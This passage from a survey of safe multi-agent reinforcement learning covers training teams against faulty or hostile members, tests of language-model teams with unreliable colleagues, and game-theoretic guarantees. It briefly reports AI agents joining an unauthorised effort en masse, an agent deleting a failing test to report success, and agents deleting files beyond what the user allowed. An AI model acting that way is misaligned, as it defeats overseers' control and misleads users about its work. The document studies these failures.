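The researchers tested the method in a small matrix game, a cooperative food-collecting game and a StarCraft II battle. They attacked each team member in turn, and also tried random actions and corrupted observations. Averaged over these disturbances, the method's reward was higher than that of the other methods by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in the food game and 25.45% in StarCraft II. Without attacks, the team cooperated about as well as one with ordinary training.

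In the StarCraft battles, a hostile teammate could hurt its team without attacking anyone. Under two older methods, a hostile unit walked away from the fight. Two teammates followed it, leaving the remaining teammate to face three enemies alone.

These results concern reward, and satisfying a constraint is harder. Suppose one vehicle in 20 never yields at the crossing and all the others always do. If the first vehicle always goes, it collides in 5% of its crossings. This is within the 10% limit, but it collides every time it meets the hostile vehicle. Changing its policy as it gathers evidence would help only at later crossings, because the collision is its first evidence that the other vehicle will not yield.

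*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies malfunctions that can start and stop within an episode. Its method, MARTA, adds two learning components to the training of an ordinary team. At each step, a "Switcher" decides whether an agent malfunctions and which one. If one does, an "Adversary" picks that agent's action, either at random or to do the most harm, and the remaining agents learn to cope.

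If the Adversary could cause a malfunction at every step without penalty, the team would learn to be far too cautious. The Switcher therefore either receives a fixed penalty for each malfunction or can trigger only a limited number. It learns to trigger them when they do the most damage. In a simulated traffic junction, it concentrated them where roads cross and where vehicles enter or leave.

When Mguni and colleagues added MARTA to QMIX, a standard algorithm, and exposed the teams to malfunctions, the final reward rose by 11.1% in the traffic junction, 21.4% in a pursuit game and 44.6% in the food game. In StarCraft it rose by 114.9% for a team of three but only 9.3% for a team of eight, perhaps because one malfunction disables a third of the smaller team. Each figure comes from just three training runs, and some gains depend heavily on the base algorithm. With VDN, another standard algorithm,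 the gain in the food game was 3.2%.

MARTA also reduced the share of traffic episodes with a collision. This is closer to a test of safety, but training imposed no limit on collisions, so it gives no guarantee about them.

The convergence proof deals with an easier problem than the one the agents face, because its central formula has the healthy agents choose their best replies after the Adversary has picked the faulty agent's action. Suppose the second vehicle malfunctions in the crossing game, where the shared reward is the sum of the two vehicles' rewards. Under the formula, the first vehicle can always do the opposite of the second, so the pair still earns 4 and the malfunction does no harm. But the vehicles actually choose at the same time, so the first vehicle can guarantee an average of only 2, by going half the time. If it does this and the faulty vehicle always goes, half of the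 crossings end in a collision.

### How many faults can a team assume?

Both training methods limit the number of faults. Li, Guo and colleagues assume that each episode has one attacker, which stays the same throughout. In most of MARTA's experiments, at most one agent malfunctions at each step, though the hardest setting allows several at once. MARTA's proofs also assume that the total number of malfunctions is finite, so new ones eventually stop even in the worst case.

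Mguni and colleagues compared MARTA directly with the method of Li, Guo and colleagues. The two performed about equally well when the same agent was at risk of a fault in every training and test episode. When the fault could move from agent to agent during a test, MARTA did better in all four environments, because the other method is trained to find a fixed faulty agent and has trouble when that agent keeps changing.

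A limit of one fault is reasonable if faults are rare and independent. In a team of ten where each agent is independently faulty in 1% of runs, two or more agents would be faulty in only about 0.4% of runs. But agents in a team often share software. If the 1% comes from a bad update that all ten have installed, all ten fail together in 1% of runs, and a team that has practised with only one faulty member has no experience of this.

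Agents can also recruit each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents joining one unauthorised effort. Faults can therefore be numerous and linked.

### Teams of language models

Many newer teams consist of language models that divide up a task and exchange messages. The models usually learn to do this from general training, and nobody trains them together under a shared constraint. Experiments with these teams therefore measure how well the models' general ability to work together holds up when a teammate is bad.

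Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, tested 13 models alongside an agent that was unreliable but not hostile. In each of 1,000 tasks, a main agent has to decide which of three candidates, if any, meets a set of conditions, and then calculate a figure for that candidate. Other agents hold the records it needs, and one of them fails the first time it is asked. It may send plausible information about the wrong thing, such as a clearance check from April when the task depends on March. It may also answer too vaguely, giving "5–30 years" of experience instead of 17, or not reply at all. The main agent can still get the correct information if it notices the problem and asks again.

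Most models coped well when a colleague failed to reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 98.7% of the tasks with reliable colleagues and 97.4% when one didn't reply. Its score fell to 77.0% when replies were vague and to 45.8% when they were about the wrong thing. In more than half of the runs with replies about the wrong thing, it never sent a follow-up question that could have corrected the mistake. The same kind of reply lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 only from 96.7% to 90.7%, but lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 92.6% to 14.5%.

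A model can easily notice when a colleague gives no answer, but it has to check the answer to catch a plausible error. Good performance with reliable colleagues did not predict which models would check. The test is also mild, because the colleague supplies the right record when asked, which a hostile colleague would not do.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes a game in which some of the agents are hostile. Each honest agent starts with a number between 0 and 50, and the group has to settle on one of these starting numbers within 50 rounds. The agents have no preference about which number is chosen. The game stops when two thirds of all the agents vote to stop.

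Even without hostile agents, the groups reached a valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The agents used small models from the Qwen3 family. The version with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and the one with 8 billion in 15.8%. Mentioning in the instructions that hostile agents might be present also lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though every agent was honest in both cases.

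Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones. Success fell further, mostly because the groups ran out of time, and they seldom settled on an invalid result. The voting rule makes stalling easy. In a group of 12 with four hostile agents, stopping takes eight votes, so if the hostile agents never vote to stop, a single honest agent can keep the game going by withholding its vote.

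Whether a stall is safe depends on the task. Two cars that both keep waiting at a crossing lose time, but two aircraft on a collision course cannot wait until they agree on which one should climb.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports a far better result. On school mathematics problems, groups of language models still reached consensus with up to six malicious members, or 85.7% of the group. Classical theory requires fewer than a third to be malicious. This is probably because an honest agent can check a mathematics answer for itself and reject a wrong one however many others support it. The number game has no right answer to check. Safety decisions can be of either kind. An agent may be able to verify that a path is clear, but which of two cars should go first is often only a matter of agreement.

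Several proposals try to make such groups more robust, including giving more weight to more confident agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that a vote weighted by self-reported confidence relies on faulty agents to report their confidence honestly. Its method instead has the receiving agents judge confidence themselves, and limits faulty agents' influence by restricting which agents communicate with each other.

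Another proposal is to appoint critics. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which agents challenged each other's work or an extra agent inspected it. With these measures, teams recovered from up to 96.4% of faulty agents' errors. This depends on the critics being reliable. If they run on the same model as the agents they check, one flaw may affect both.

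### Missing parts of the constrained game

These experiments measure correct answers and agreements, not whether expected costs stay within a limit. A constrained Markov game needs a known state, a measurable cost and a defined set of actions, and teams of language models rarely have any of these in a usable form.

In the hand task, the state is a list of physical quantities, such as positions and speeds, and a simulator can supply all of them during training even if each agent sees only some. In the tasks of Huang et al., the situation also includes every coworker's private records and the messages each has read, and nobody in a real office has a complete list of these.

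Cost is even harder to measure. A program can easily detect that a finger has moved too far, but it takes judgement to decide whether a message gave away a trade secret or a deletion went beyond what the user had allowed. Unless someone can turn that judgement into a number, an algorithm such as MACPO has no expected cost to keep within a limit.

A robot's actions also have physical limits, and in the hand experiment a small change in an observation could change an agent's action probabilities by only a limited amount. Language models, by contrast, can write any text and use any command that their tools allow. A bound such as $mL\epsilon B$ is of little use when a small change in a message can have a large effect. For example, replacing "March" with "April" in a report can reverse the decision that depends on it.

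A clearly stated rule may not reach the agent that needs it. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the term *constraint drift* for the way a safety rule loses its effect as a team summarizes, delegates and acts. Suppose a user asks a team of coding agents to repair a login system and forbids them to delete anything outside its code. One agent summarizes the instructions as "clean up irrelevant files". Another follows the summary and deletes files that the user wanted to keep.

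Every agent in this example did what it was told, yet the team broke the constraint. Drift can take other forms. Permission to read a file may turn into permission to edit it as one agent delegates to another. A password may end up in an internal message. The team may keep no record of why an action was allowed. An agent may delete a failing test so that it can report success, because it treats the rule against doing so as one more factor to weigh.

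Constrained learning cannot solve this alone because it takes the cost signal as given, and a rule may have stopped working before anyone measures a cost. Checking the team's final answer doesn't solve it either. When Li, Ma and colleagues replayed runs from a benchmark on privacy leaks, filtering the final output made the answers look safe, but the internal messages remained exposed.

One proposal is to store each rule as a signed record outside the agents' conversation. Before any critical action, a program checks that the action follows the current rules and that the agent has the authority to take it, and blocks the action if either check fails. Under idealized assumptions, every critical action that goes ahead complies with the recorded rules, even if some agents have forgotten them or try to break them.

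One of these assumptions is that the program can correctly predict what an action will do, including what it will delete or disclose. This is realistic for a command that can access only one folder. Predicting the effects of a message to another agent requires the same judgement that made the cost hard to measure.

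## When can an agent keep its constraints whatever the others do?

Practising with faulty teammates prepares an agent only for the faults that come up in training. A worst-case guarantee has no such gap, because it covers everything the other agents are able to do. Safety alone is a poor goal, though, since a car that never leaves the garage keeps every constraint. What a designer wants is the highest reward that a safe policy can be sure of:

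$$\max_{\pi^i}\;\min_{\pi^{-i}}\;J_R^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\pi^{-i}}\;J_C^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\le d^i ,$$

where $J_R^i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward. This is the *robust constrained problem*. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, pose it for one agent and one adversary. Their example is a car merging into a busy lane. If it merges aggressively, another driver may block it, and if it hesitates, the others may speed up and close the gap.

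The formula searches over the other agents' policies twice, once for the lowest reward and once for the highest cost, and the two searches may find different policies.

### The crossing game against an unknown partner

If the two vehicles go with probabilities $p$ and $q$, they collide with probability $pq$. This is highest when the second vehicle always goes, so the worst-case constraint is $p\le0.1$.

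The first vehicle's expected reward, $3p(1-q)+(1-p)q$, changes in a straight line as $q$ changes, so its lowest value is at $q=0$ or $q=1$.

| First vehicle goes with probability | Reward if the partner always yields | Reward if the partner always goes | Collisions if the partner always goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 25% |

The best safe choice is $p=0.1$, which guarantees a reward of 0.3. Without the constraint, the first vehicle could guarantee 0.75 by going a quarter of the time, but a partner who always goes would then cause a collision in one of every four crossings.

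At $p=0.1$, the partner that reduces the first vehicle's reward the most, to 0.3, is the one that always yields. The first vehicle also yields nine times out of ten, so usually neither moves. The partner that causes the most collisions, at a rate of 10%, leaves the first vehicle with a reward of 0.9. No single partner can cause both the 0.3 reward and the 10% collision rate.

### Why one simulated adversary is not enough

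Because the worst case for reward can differ from the worst case for harm, a popular kind of algorithm is harder to make robust. MAPPO-Lagrangian weights harm by $\lambda$ and maximizes $J_R-\lambda(J_C-d)$. If it is trained against a single adversary that minimizes the same expression, that adversary has to compromise between lowering the reward and causing harm.

In the crossing game, such training has an equilibrium at a collision penalty of about 1.48. There the adversary goes in 55% of crossings and the first vehicle in 18%. They collide in exactly 10%, the allowed rate, so the penalty does not rise. On the road, however, a partner who always goes would collide with the first vehicle in 18% of crossings.

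Using one adversary for the reward and another for the cost repairs this example, where a Lagrange multiplier of 3 then gives the correct guarantee of 0.3, but it doesn't always work. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two states, two actions and one transition probability known only to lie in an interval. Even with separate worst cases for reward and safety, the value from optimizing the multiplier differs from the best that a safe policy can achieve. Ordinary constrained problems with a single agent have no such *duality gap*, provided some policy is safe by some margin. Ma and colleagues add that a gap removes the usual argument that a multiplier-based algorithm will succeed, but does not prove that it will fail.

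The gap also depends on which policies the agent may use. If the agent can draw one of several complete policies at random before a run starts, the same unknown transition law applies to all of them, so the worst case for the mixture is no worse than the average of their separate worst cases. This is enough to close the gap if some policy is safe by a positive margin.

Ma and colleagues drop the price altogether. In outline, their algorithm improves safety whenever a worst-case constraint is broken and improves reward otherwise. Ganguly and colleagues keep a penalty but make it one-sided. Written for costs, their agent maximizes

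$$\min_{\pi^{-i}}\Big[J_R-\lambda\max(0,\;J_C-d)\Big]$$

with a fixed, large $\lambda$. A policy earns no credit for staying well below the limit. In the crossing game, the solution is $p=(1+0.1\lambda)/(4+\lambda)$. This is 0.143 for a penalty of 10 and 0.106 for a penalty of 100, so it approaches 0.1 but always stays slightly unsafe.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that the average violation per episode tends to zero as training goes on, if the penalty grows with the planned number of episodes. They measure violations against the adversary the algorithm picked for each episode, which may not be the most harmful one. The learner also controls that adversary during training, so the method needs a simulator or a cooperative training partner.

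### What the existence theorems assume

The robust constrained problem has no solution if every policy is unsafe against some possible opponent, as when two cars meet head-on in a lane without markings. Game theorists encountered this difficulty when studying whether constrained games have equilibria. A *constrained Nash equilibrium* is like the generalized Nash equilibrium that Li and Azizan's teams reach, except that each agent has its own reward and constraints.

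*Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2007) proves that such an equilibrium exists in one class of games. Each player has its own state, which only its own actions influence, and cannot observe the other players' states or actions. The players affect each other only through their costs, much as radio transmitters interfere when they raise their power. All costs are long-run averages.

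The theorem has two main assumptions. One is that each player's state settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. The other is the *strong Slater condition*: there is a margin $\eta>0$ such that every player $i$ has a policy $\pi^i$ with

$$J_C^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})\le d^i-\eta\quad\text{for every }\pi^{-i}.$$

This is a worst-case guarantee with a positive margin, which is 0.1 for a vehicle that always yields in the crossing game. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that agents can protect themselves, and deduces that an equilibrium exists.

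The proof uses best replies. If the others' policies are fixed, player $i$ faces a one-agent problem, which Altman and colleagues write as a linear program. Its unknowns are the shares of time the player spends on each state-action pair. At an equilibrium, every player's solution is a best reply to the others' solutions. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists if the best replies have no sudden breaks as the others' policies vary, but such breaks can occur without the margin.

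A stricter version of the crossing game, for example, has no equilibrium. The limit on collisions is zero, and the second driver has no constraint and wants the insurance money. Going costs this driver 0.5 and a collision pays 1, for an expected gain of $q(p-0.5)$. If $q$ is above zero, the first vehicle has to yield every time, so the second driver loses money by going and stops. Once $q$ is zero, the first vehicle can safely go every time, which makes going profitable for the second driver again.

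With the limit back at 0.1, there is an equilibrium at $p=0.5$ and $q=0.2$. The first vehicle cannot go more often, because $0.5\times0.2$ already equals the limit, and the second driver gains nothing by changing.

The equilibrium policy may not be the protective policy that the theorem assumed. In the original crossing game, each vehicle does best by going as often as the constraint allows, as long as the other goes less than 75% of the time. In one equilibrium, both go with probability 0.316, since $0.316^2$ is about 0.1, and each earns about 0.87. If one of them starts to go every time, the collision rate rises to 31.6%, about three times the limit. The other vehicle could have kept the rate within the limit by going at most 10% of the time.

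The alternative is to limit each agent to policies that keep its constraint in the worst case, and look for an equilibrium among those policies. In a one-step game, such an equilibrium exists whenever each agent has a worst-case-safe policy, even one with no safety margin, because any mixture of two such policies is also safe. In the crossing game, both vehicles then go with probability 0.1, collide in 1% of crossings, and earn 0.36 each.

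This argument fails when an agent acts over several steps. Suppose harm occurs only if the agent takes a risk at two successive steps. A policy that takes only the first risk is safe, and so is one that takes only the second. But a policy that tosses a fresh coin at each step to decide which of these to follow takes both risks a quarter of the time.

### A weaker condition

Equilibria exist under a milder assumption. In *Constrained discounted stochastic games*, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2021) study games with discounted costs and one shared state that all players influence, as in the constrained Markov games defined earlier. For the constraints, they assume only that, for any fixed policies of the others, each player has a policy that keeps its costs strictly below their limits. If the number of states is countable and some technical conditions on continuity and the size of the costs hold, an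 equilibrium exists in policies that depend only on the current state.

If an agent's safe policy depends on the other agents' choices, there may be no single safety margin that holds for all of those choices. *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2022) also uses an intermediate condition, in which the policy can still depend on the others' choices but the margin cannot shrink to zero. In games with finitely many states and actions, the weaker condition implies the intermediate one.

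The same paper shows that even when no Slater condition holds, for any $\varepsilon>0$ there are policies that exceed the limits by at most $\varepsilon$ and from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by a permitted change. In the insurance game with a limit of zero, $p=0.5$ and $q=2\varepsilon$ give such policies. Exact equilibria of this simple kind may not exist when the states form a continuum, such as positions on a road.

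*A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (2012) notes that the strong Slater condition is unnecessary for a player whose constraints do not depend on the other player's strategy. This exemption would cover a cap on how often a car uses its horn, but not a cap on collisions, which also depend on what other drivers do.

### A safe reply to every policy, but no safe policy

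The strong and weak conditions can differ with only two constraints. Suppose a robot and a stranger's robot enter a warehouse at the same moment, each by the left or the right aisle. They block the fire exit if both go left and spill chemicals if both go right. The first robot must keep the probability of each accident to at most 0.3.

| | Stranger goes left ($l$) | Stranger goes right ($r$) |
|---|---|---|
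| **Robot goes left ($L$)** | Blocked exit | No accident |
| **Robot goes right ($R$)** | No accident | Spill |

Let $x$ be the probability that the robot goes left and $y$ the probability that the stranger does. The exit is blocked with probability $xy$, and chemicals spill with probability $(1-x)(1-y)$.

If the robot knows $y$, it can choose $x=1-y$. Both probabilities then equal $y(1-y)$, which is at most 0.25, so the weak condition holds with a margin of 0.05.

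If the robot has to choose first, a stranger who always goes left blocks the exit with probability $x$, which depends on the robot's policy, and a stranger who always goes right causes a spill with probability $1-x$. At least one of these probabilities is 0.5 or more, so no robot policy is safe against all strangers, even though the robot has a safe reply to everything the stranger might do and an equilibrium exists.

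With one constraint and one opponent, this cannot happen in a one-shot game. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that, when both sides may randomize over finitely many actions,

$$\min_x\max_y C(x,y)=\max_y\min_x C(x,y),$$

where $C$ is the expected cost. If the robot can answer every $y$ with a cost of at most $d$, the right-hand side is at most $d$. The left-hand side is then at most $d$ as well, and some single $x$ is safe against every $y$. For the two drivers in the unmarked lane, where $C$ is the probability of a collision, both sides equal 0.5.

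The theorem extends to games with many steps. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes (Grand-Clément, 2026), recounts that when two players have directly opposed interests and the payoff is discounted, both have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. So with a single discounted cost, the cost under optimal play is the same whichever player chooses a strategy first.

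With two constraints, the gap returns because the opponent can choose which limit to attack after the robot has committed itself. If the two robots meet repeatedly, the robot can bring both average costs back below their limits by adapting to the opponent's past actions.

### A partner as an uncertain environment

Much of the theory of worst-case decisions does not mention other agents. It studies *robust Markov decision processes*, in which one agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some *uncertainty set*, and it prepares for the worst of them. An unknown partner fits this description. If the partner chooses action $b$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi^{-i}(b\mid s)$, then agent $i$ experiences the transition law

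$$\bar P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi^{-i}(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

Each possible partner gives one such law, and all possible partners together give the uncertainty set.

An uncertainty set is *s-rectangular* if "nature", the imaginary opponent that selects the law, chooses separately in each state, and *(s,a)-rectangular* if it chooses separately for each action in each state. Grand-Clément shows that the first corresponds to a game in which nature and the agent move at the same time, and the second to a game in which nature moves after seeing the agent's action.

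Matching pennies shows how much this changes the worst case. The agent and its partner each show heads or tails, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 if they match. A partner who doesn't see the agent's coin shows heads with the same probability whatever the agent does, so if the agent tosses its coin fairly, its expected cost is 0.5 against every such partner. If nature may choose the partner's move separately for each of the agent's actions, it answers heads with heads and tails with tails, and the cost is 1.

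A similar loss occurs in the crossing game. The limit on $p$ is unchanged, because a partner who always goes causes the most collisions in either case. But the guaranteed reward falls from 0.3 to 0, because nature answers Go with Go and Yield with Yield, and the first vehicle gets nothing from either. No real partner could do this when the vehicles choose simultaneously.

An (s,a)-rectangular set is still the right model for some dangers. Ice, for example, may lengthen braking without affecting acceleration. The model also fits a driver who decides to block a car only after seeing it edge out, because that driver moves second, at least if a single step includes the reaction. It is convenient too, because in a discounted problem the agent has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize. For the same reason, it is misleading in matching pennies, where the agent can protect itself only by randomizing.

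A hostile partner can also remember the past and change its behaviour, whereas nature in a robust decision process fixes its law once. This difference matters less than it seems once the agent commits to a policy that depends only on the current state. The partner then faces an ordinary one-agent decision problem, and for a discounted cost it can do as much harm with a policy that depends only on the state as with any more elaborate plan.

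A partner that cannot see the state is weaker, and the agent can exploit this. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, nature chooses at each step between two transition laws for the whole system, without seeing the agent's state. The best policy takes one action with probability 5/8 at the first step and 1/2 afterwards, which guarantees 0.3125. A policy that stays the same over time can guarantee at most 0.3.

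### Robust Markov games

A *robust Markov game* has several players and an uncertain transition law. Each player usually judges a set of policies by the law that is worst for that player. In a *robust Nash equilibrium*, no player can improve their own worst case by deviating. McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024) prove in *Roping in Uncertainty* that such an equilibrium exists for s-rectangular uncertainty under mild conditions.

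McMahan and colleagues show that finding a robust equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known or expected. This holds even for two players with opposed interests who play once and are unsure only of the rewards. The same game is easy to solve when the rewards are known. Uncertainty makes it harder because each player guards against a different worst case, so one player's worst-case loss no longer equals the other's gain. The problem is still easy for some common uncertainty sets in which the effects of the two players' policies separate.

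*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the policies must remain an equilibrium for every possible law. Such an equilibrium may not exist even if each law has one. For example, if either of two roads may be closed, a lone driver has a best road in each case but no road that is best in both. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, gives a learning algorithm that returns either an approximate equilibrium or a proof that no exact one exists. The algorithm controls both players while it learns.

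The usual robust equilibrium is seriously limited as a safety guarantee among non-compliant agents, because each player considers the worst transition law but still assumes that the others follow their equilibrium policies. A team can therefore be prepared for changes in the environment and still be unprotected when another agent deviates from its policy. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) accordingly lists robustness to changes in other agents' policies as a different line of research.

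A large enough uncertainty set could cover such drivers too. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) averages the transition law over the others' expected actions and then allows every law within total variation distance $\rho$ of this average. If the others' action probabilities shift by at most $\rho$ in each state, the resulting law stays inside the set. But a partner who departs completely from its policy may need $\rho=1$, and the set then contains every possible law, including one that moves a parked car into the middle of a motorway in one step. A guarantee against that would be worth little, and the explicit set of laws that real partners can produce is much smaller.

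Even for small $\rho$, the order of averaging matters. In an example from Wang, the others are equally likely to steer an agent into a state with value 0 or a state with value 1, and nature may move up to half of the probability. If nature changes the distribution for each joint action separately, it cannot worsen the bad outcome and can reduce the good one to 0.5, so the average is 0.25. If it changes the averaged distribution, it can move all the probability of the good state to the bad one, so the value is 0.

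Most recent results concern how much data learning requires. Earlier bounds for the standard (s,a)-rectangular model grew with the number of joint actions. Wang's bound for the same model depends only on the largest number of actions any one agent has, but it grows faster as the allowed error shrinks. For example, ignoring logarithmic factors, Wang's bound is smaller than the earlier one when the allowed error is 1 but larger when it is 0.1. This comparison assumes ten agents with five actions each, runs of ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and $\rho=0.1$.

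Wang's algorithm finds a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator recommends actions and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. This guarantee again depends on everyone else following them.

*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) lets agents learn from direct interaction, without a simulator that can be set to any state, and allows function classes as broad as neural networks. Its uncertainty sets exclude any next state that the training environment never produces from the same state and actions, because agents cannot learn about what they never see. This exclusion is reasonable when a model of friction is slightly inaccurate, but a hostile partner may cause situations that never came up in training.

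None of these results on learning in robust Markov games includes a constraint. They all concern reward.

### How much work joins robustness and constraints?

Very little work on games with several agents ensures that an agent keeps its constraints whatever the others do. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) clearly states the one-agent problem, which is to maximize the worst-case reward while satisfying the constraints for every model in the uncertainty set. Its algorithm uses a Lagrange multiplier to penalize constraint violations, and Ma and colleagues later pointed out that it assumes no duality gap.

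He, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust and Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Electric Vehicle Rebalancing Method*, brought the two ideas into a multi-agent system. Their agents are the regions of a city, each of which sends empty or low-battery electric taxis to neighbouring regions. The shared reward is higher when the taxis drive less, and the constraint requires taxis and charging points to be spread fairly across the city. Both have to hold up when the simulator is wrong. For each state and joint action, the true law may be any mixture

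$$(1-\delta)\,\tilde p+\delta\,q ,$$

where $\tilde p$ is the simulator's law and $q$ can be anything.

In tests based on data from a real electric taxi system, the method did better than a non-robust method on both fairness and driving distance. The paper reports improvements of 19.6% and 75.8%, but which figure belongs to which measure differs between its abstract and introduction.

The regions all cooperate and share one policy, and the uncertainty comes from passengers and traffic. The mixture could also represent a region that departs from its policy in up to a fraction $\delta$ of its decisions, since the rest still follow the simulator's law. A region that always departs from its policy would fit only if $\delta$ were 1. He and colleagues also train with a penalty on harm, and because of the duality gap, there is no general proof that their method finds the best safe policy.

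Three years later, Ma and colleagues named this as the first work to consider robustness and constraints together in a multi-agent system, and they described many topics in the area as unexplored. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) posed a constrained game against an adversary, with the constraint applying at every state instead of on average. Ganguly and colleagues therefore claim too much when they call their later work the first study of safety-constrained learning against an explicit adversary.

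Verification comes closest to providing a usable certificate, but it assumes a model that is known except for some transition probabilities, which are given as ranges. He and Parker extended the model checker PRISM-games to games of this kind. When two sides have opposed interests, the software computes what one side can achieve if the other side's behaviour and the probabilities are both as unfavourable as possible. It can establish, for instance, whether a drone has at least a 95% chance of reaching its target safely regardless of what other aircraft do. Each calculation concerns one objective, so it can confirm that a safe policy exists but does not find the safe policy with the highest reward.

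These works cover a single agent in an uncertain environment, a single agent facing one adversary, and a cooperative team in an uncertain environment. None covers several self-interested agents, each with its own reward and its own worst-case constraint.

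## Can an agent learn to stay safe against an opponent that keeps changing?

In the warehouse example, the first robot has a safe reply to each of the stranger's policies, but no single policy that is safe against all of them. If the two robots meet every morning, the first can respond to what happened in earlier meetings. The stranger may also remember those meetings and can change its behaviour at any time. The limits now apply to long-run averages, so each kind of accident may happen in at most 30% of meetings.

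### Steering average costs

David Blackwell's theory of *approachability*, from 1956, deals with such problems. Suppose every round produces a list of costs, one for each constraint, and let $T$ be the set of acceptable averages. $T$ must be closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and every straight line between two of its points. Blackwell's theorem states that an agent can bring its average costs ever closer to $T$, whatever the opponent does, if and only if

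$$\text{for every mix } q \text{ of the opponent's actions there is a mix } p \text{ of the agent's with } c(p,q)\in T,$$

where $c(p,q)$ is the list of expected costs in one round. The reply $p$ may depend on $q$, yet the agent never has to know $q$.

Before each round, the agent measures how far each average cost so far exceeds its limit and uses these excesses as weights. It then picks the mix of actions that minimizes the worst-case weighted sum of the next round's costs. The weighted sum is a single number, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies, and one mix is good enough against every opponent.

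In the warehouse, let $e_1$ be the amount by which the average for blocked exits exceeds its limit, and $e_2$ the same for spills, with each set to zero if the average is within its limit. When either is positive, the robot goes left with probability $e_2/(e_1+e_2)$ and otherwise goes right. If only blocked exits are too frequent, it always goes right. If both are equally excessive, it goes each way with equal probability. The expected cost of the next meeting, weighted by these excesses, is then $e_1e_2/(e_1+e_2)$ whatever the stranger does. This is at most $0.25(e_1+e_2)$, whereas costs exactly at both limits would give $0.3(e_1+e_2)$, so each meeting tends to pull the averages back toward their limits.

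After $N$ meetings, the root-mean-square distance from the acceptable set is at most $\sqrt{1.09/N}$, or about 0.01 after 10,000 meetings. Against a stranger who always goes left, a robot that tosses a coin every time blocks the exit in half of the meetings, while the adaptive robot blocks it in at most about 30%.

Adapting cannot help an agent that has no safe reply, such as a driver in the unmarked lane whose oncoming driver tosses a coin.

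### The best safe reward in hindsight

The agent must also do its task well while staying safe. Learning theorists usually measure performance by *regret*, which is how much more the best fixed policy would have earned against the opponent's actual moves than the agent did. James Hannan proved in 1957 that, without constraints, an agent in a repeated game can make its average regret approach zero against any opponent.

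*Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) adds limits on average costs. Here $q$ is now the actual frequencies of the opponent's moves. The benchmark, $r^*(q)$, is the highest average reward that a fixed mix of actions could have earned against those moves while staying within the limits.

If an agent has a safe reply to every mix, it can always secure the lowest value of $r^*$. In the crossing game, the lowest value is about 0.70, when the second vehicle goes in 55% of crossings. An adaptive vehicle can therefore average at least 0.70 in the long run and keep collisions to 10% of crossings, while the best fixed policy guarantees only 0.3.

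$r^*(q)$ is higher against a more lenient opponent, but Mannor and colleagues show that an agent cannot always achieve it. The table gives their counterexample as a driving game, with costs rescaled to 0 and 1. The game allows near misses in at most half of the rounds.

| | Other driver hangs back | Other driver cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent drives fast** | Reward 1 | Reward 1 and a near miss |
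| **Agent drives slowly** | Reward 0 | Reward −1 |

Let $q$ be the fraction of rounds in which the other driver cuts in. If $q\le\frac12$, an agent that always drove fast would have kept the limit, so $r^*(q)=1$. For larger $q$, it may drive fast in only $1/(2q)$ of the rounds, which gives

$$r^*(q)=\frac12+\frac1{2q}-q .$$

This falls to 0 when the other driver always cuts in. The opponent can keep the agent below $r^*$ as follows.

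1. It cuts in at every round until the agent's overall share of fast rounds is at most three quarters.
2. It hangs back for the same number of rounds and then returns to the first step.

The first step always ends, because an agent that kept driving fast more than three quarters of the time would eventually have too many near misses. At the end of the second step, the opponent has cut in during exactly half of all rounds, so $r^*$ is 1. The agent could match this only by driving fast in almost every round. But it had driven fast in at most three quarters of the rounds when the second step began, and that step makes up at most half of all rounds. The agent has therefore driven fast in at most seven eighths of the rounds, and its average reward is at most $\frac78$. The cycle repeats forever, so the regret never vanishes.

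The agent can attain the *convex hull* of $r^*$, written $r_c$, the highest convex function that nowhere exceeds $r^*$. In the driving game, this is the straight line $r_c(q)=1-q$, so at $q=\frac12$ the agent can guarantee 0.5 instead of 1.

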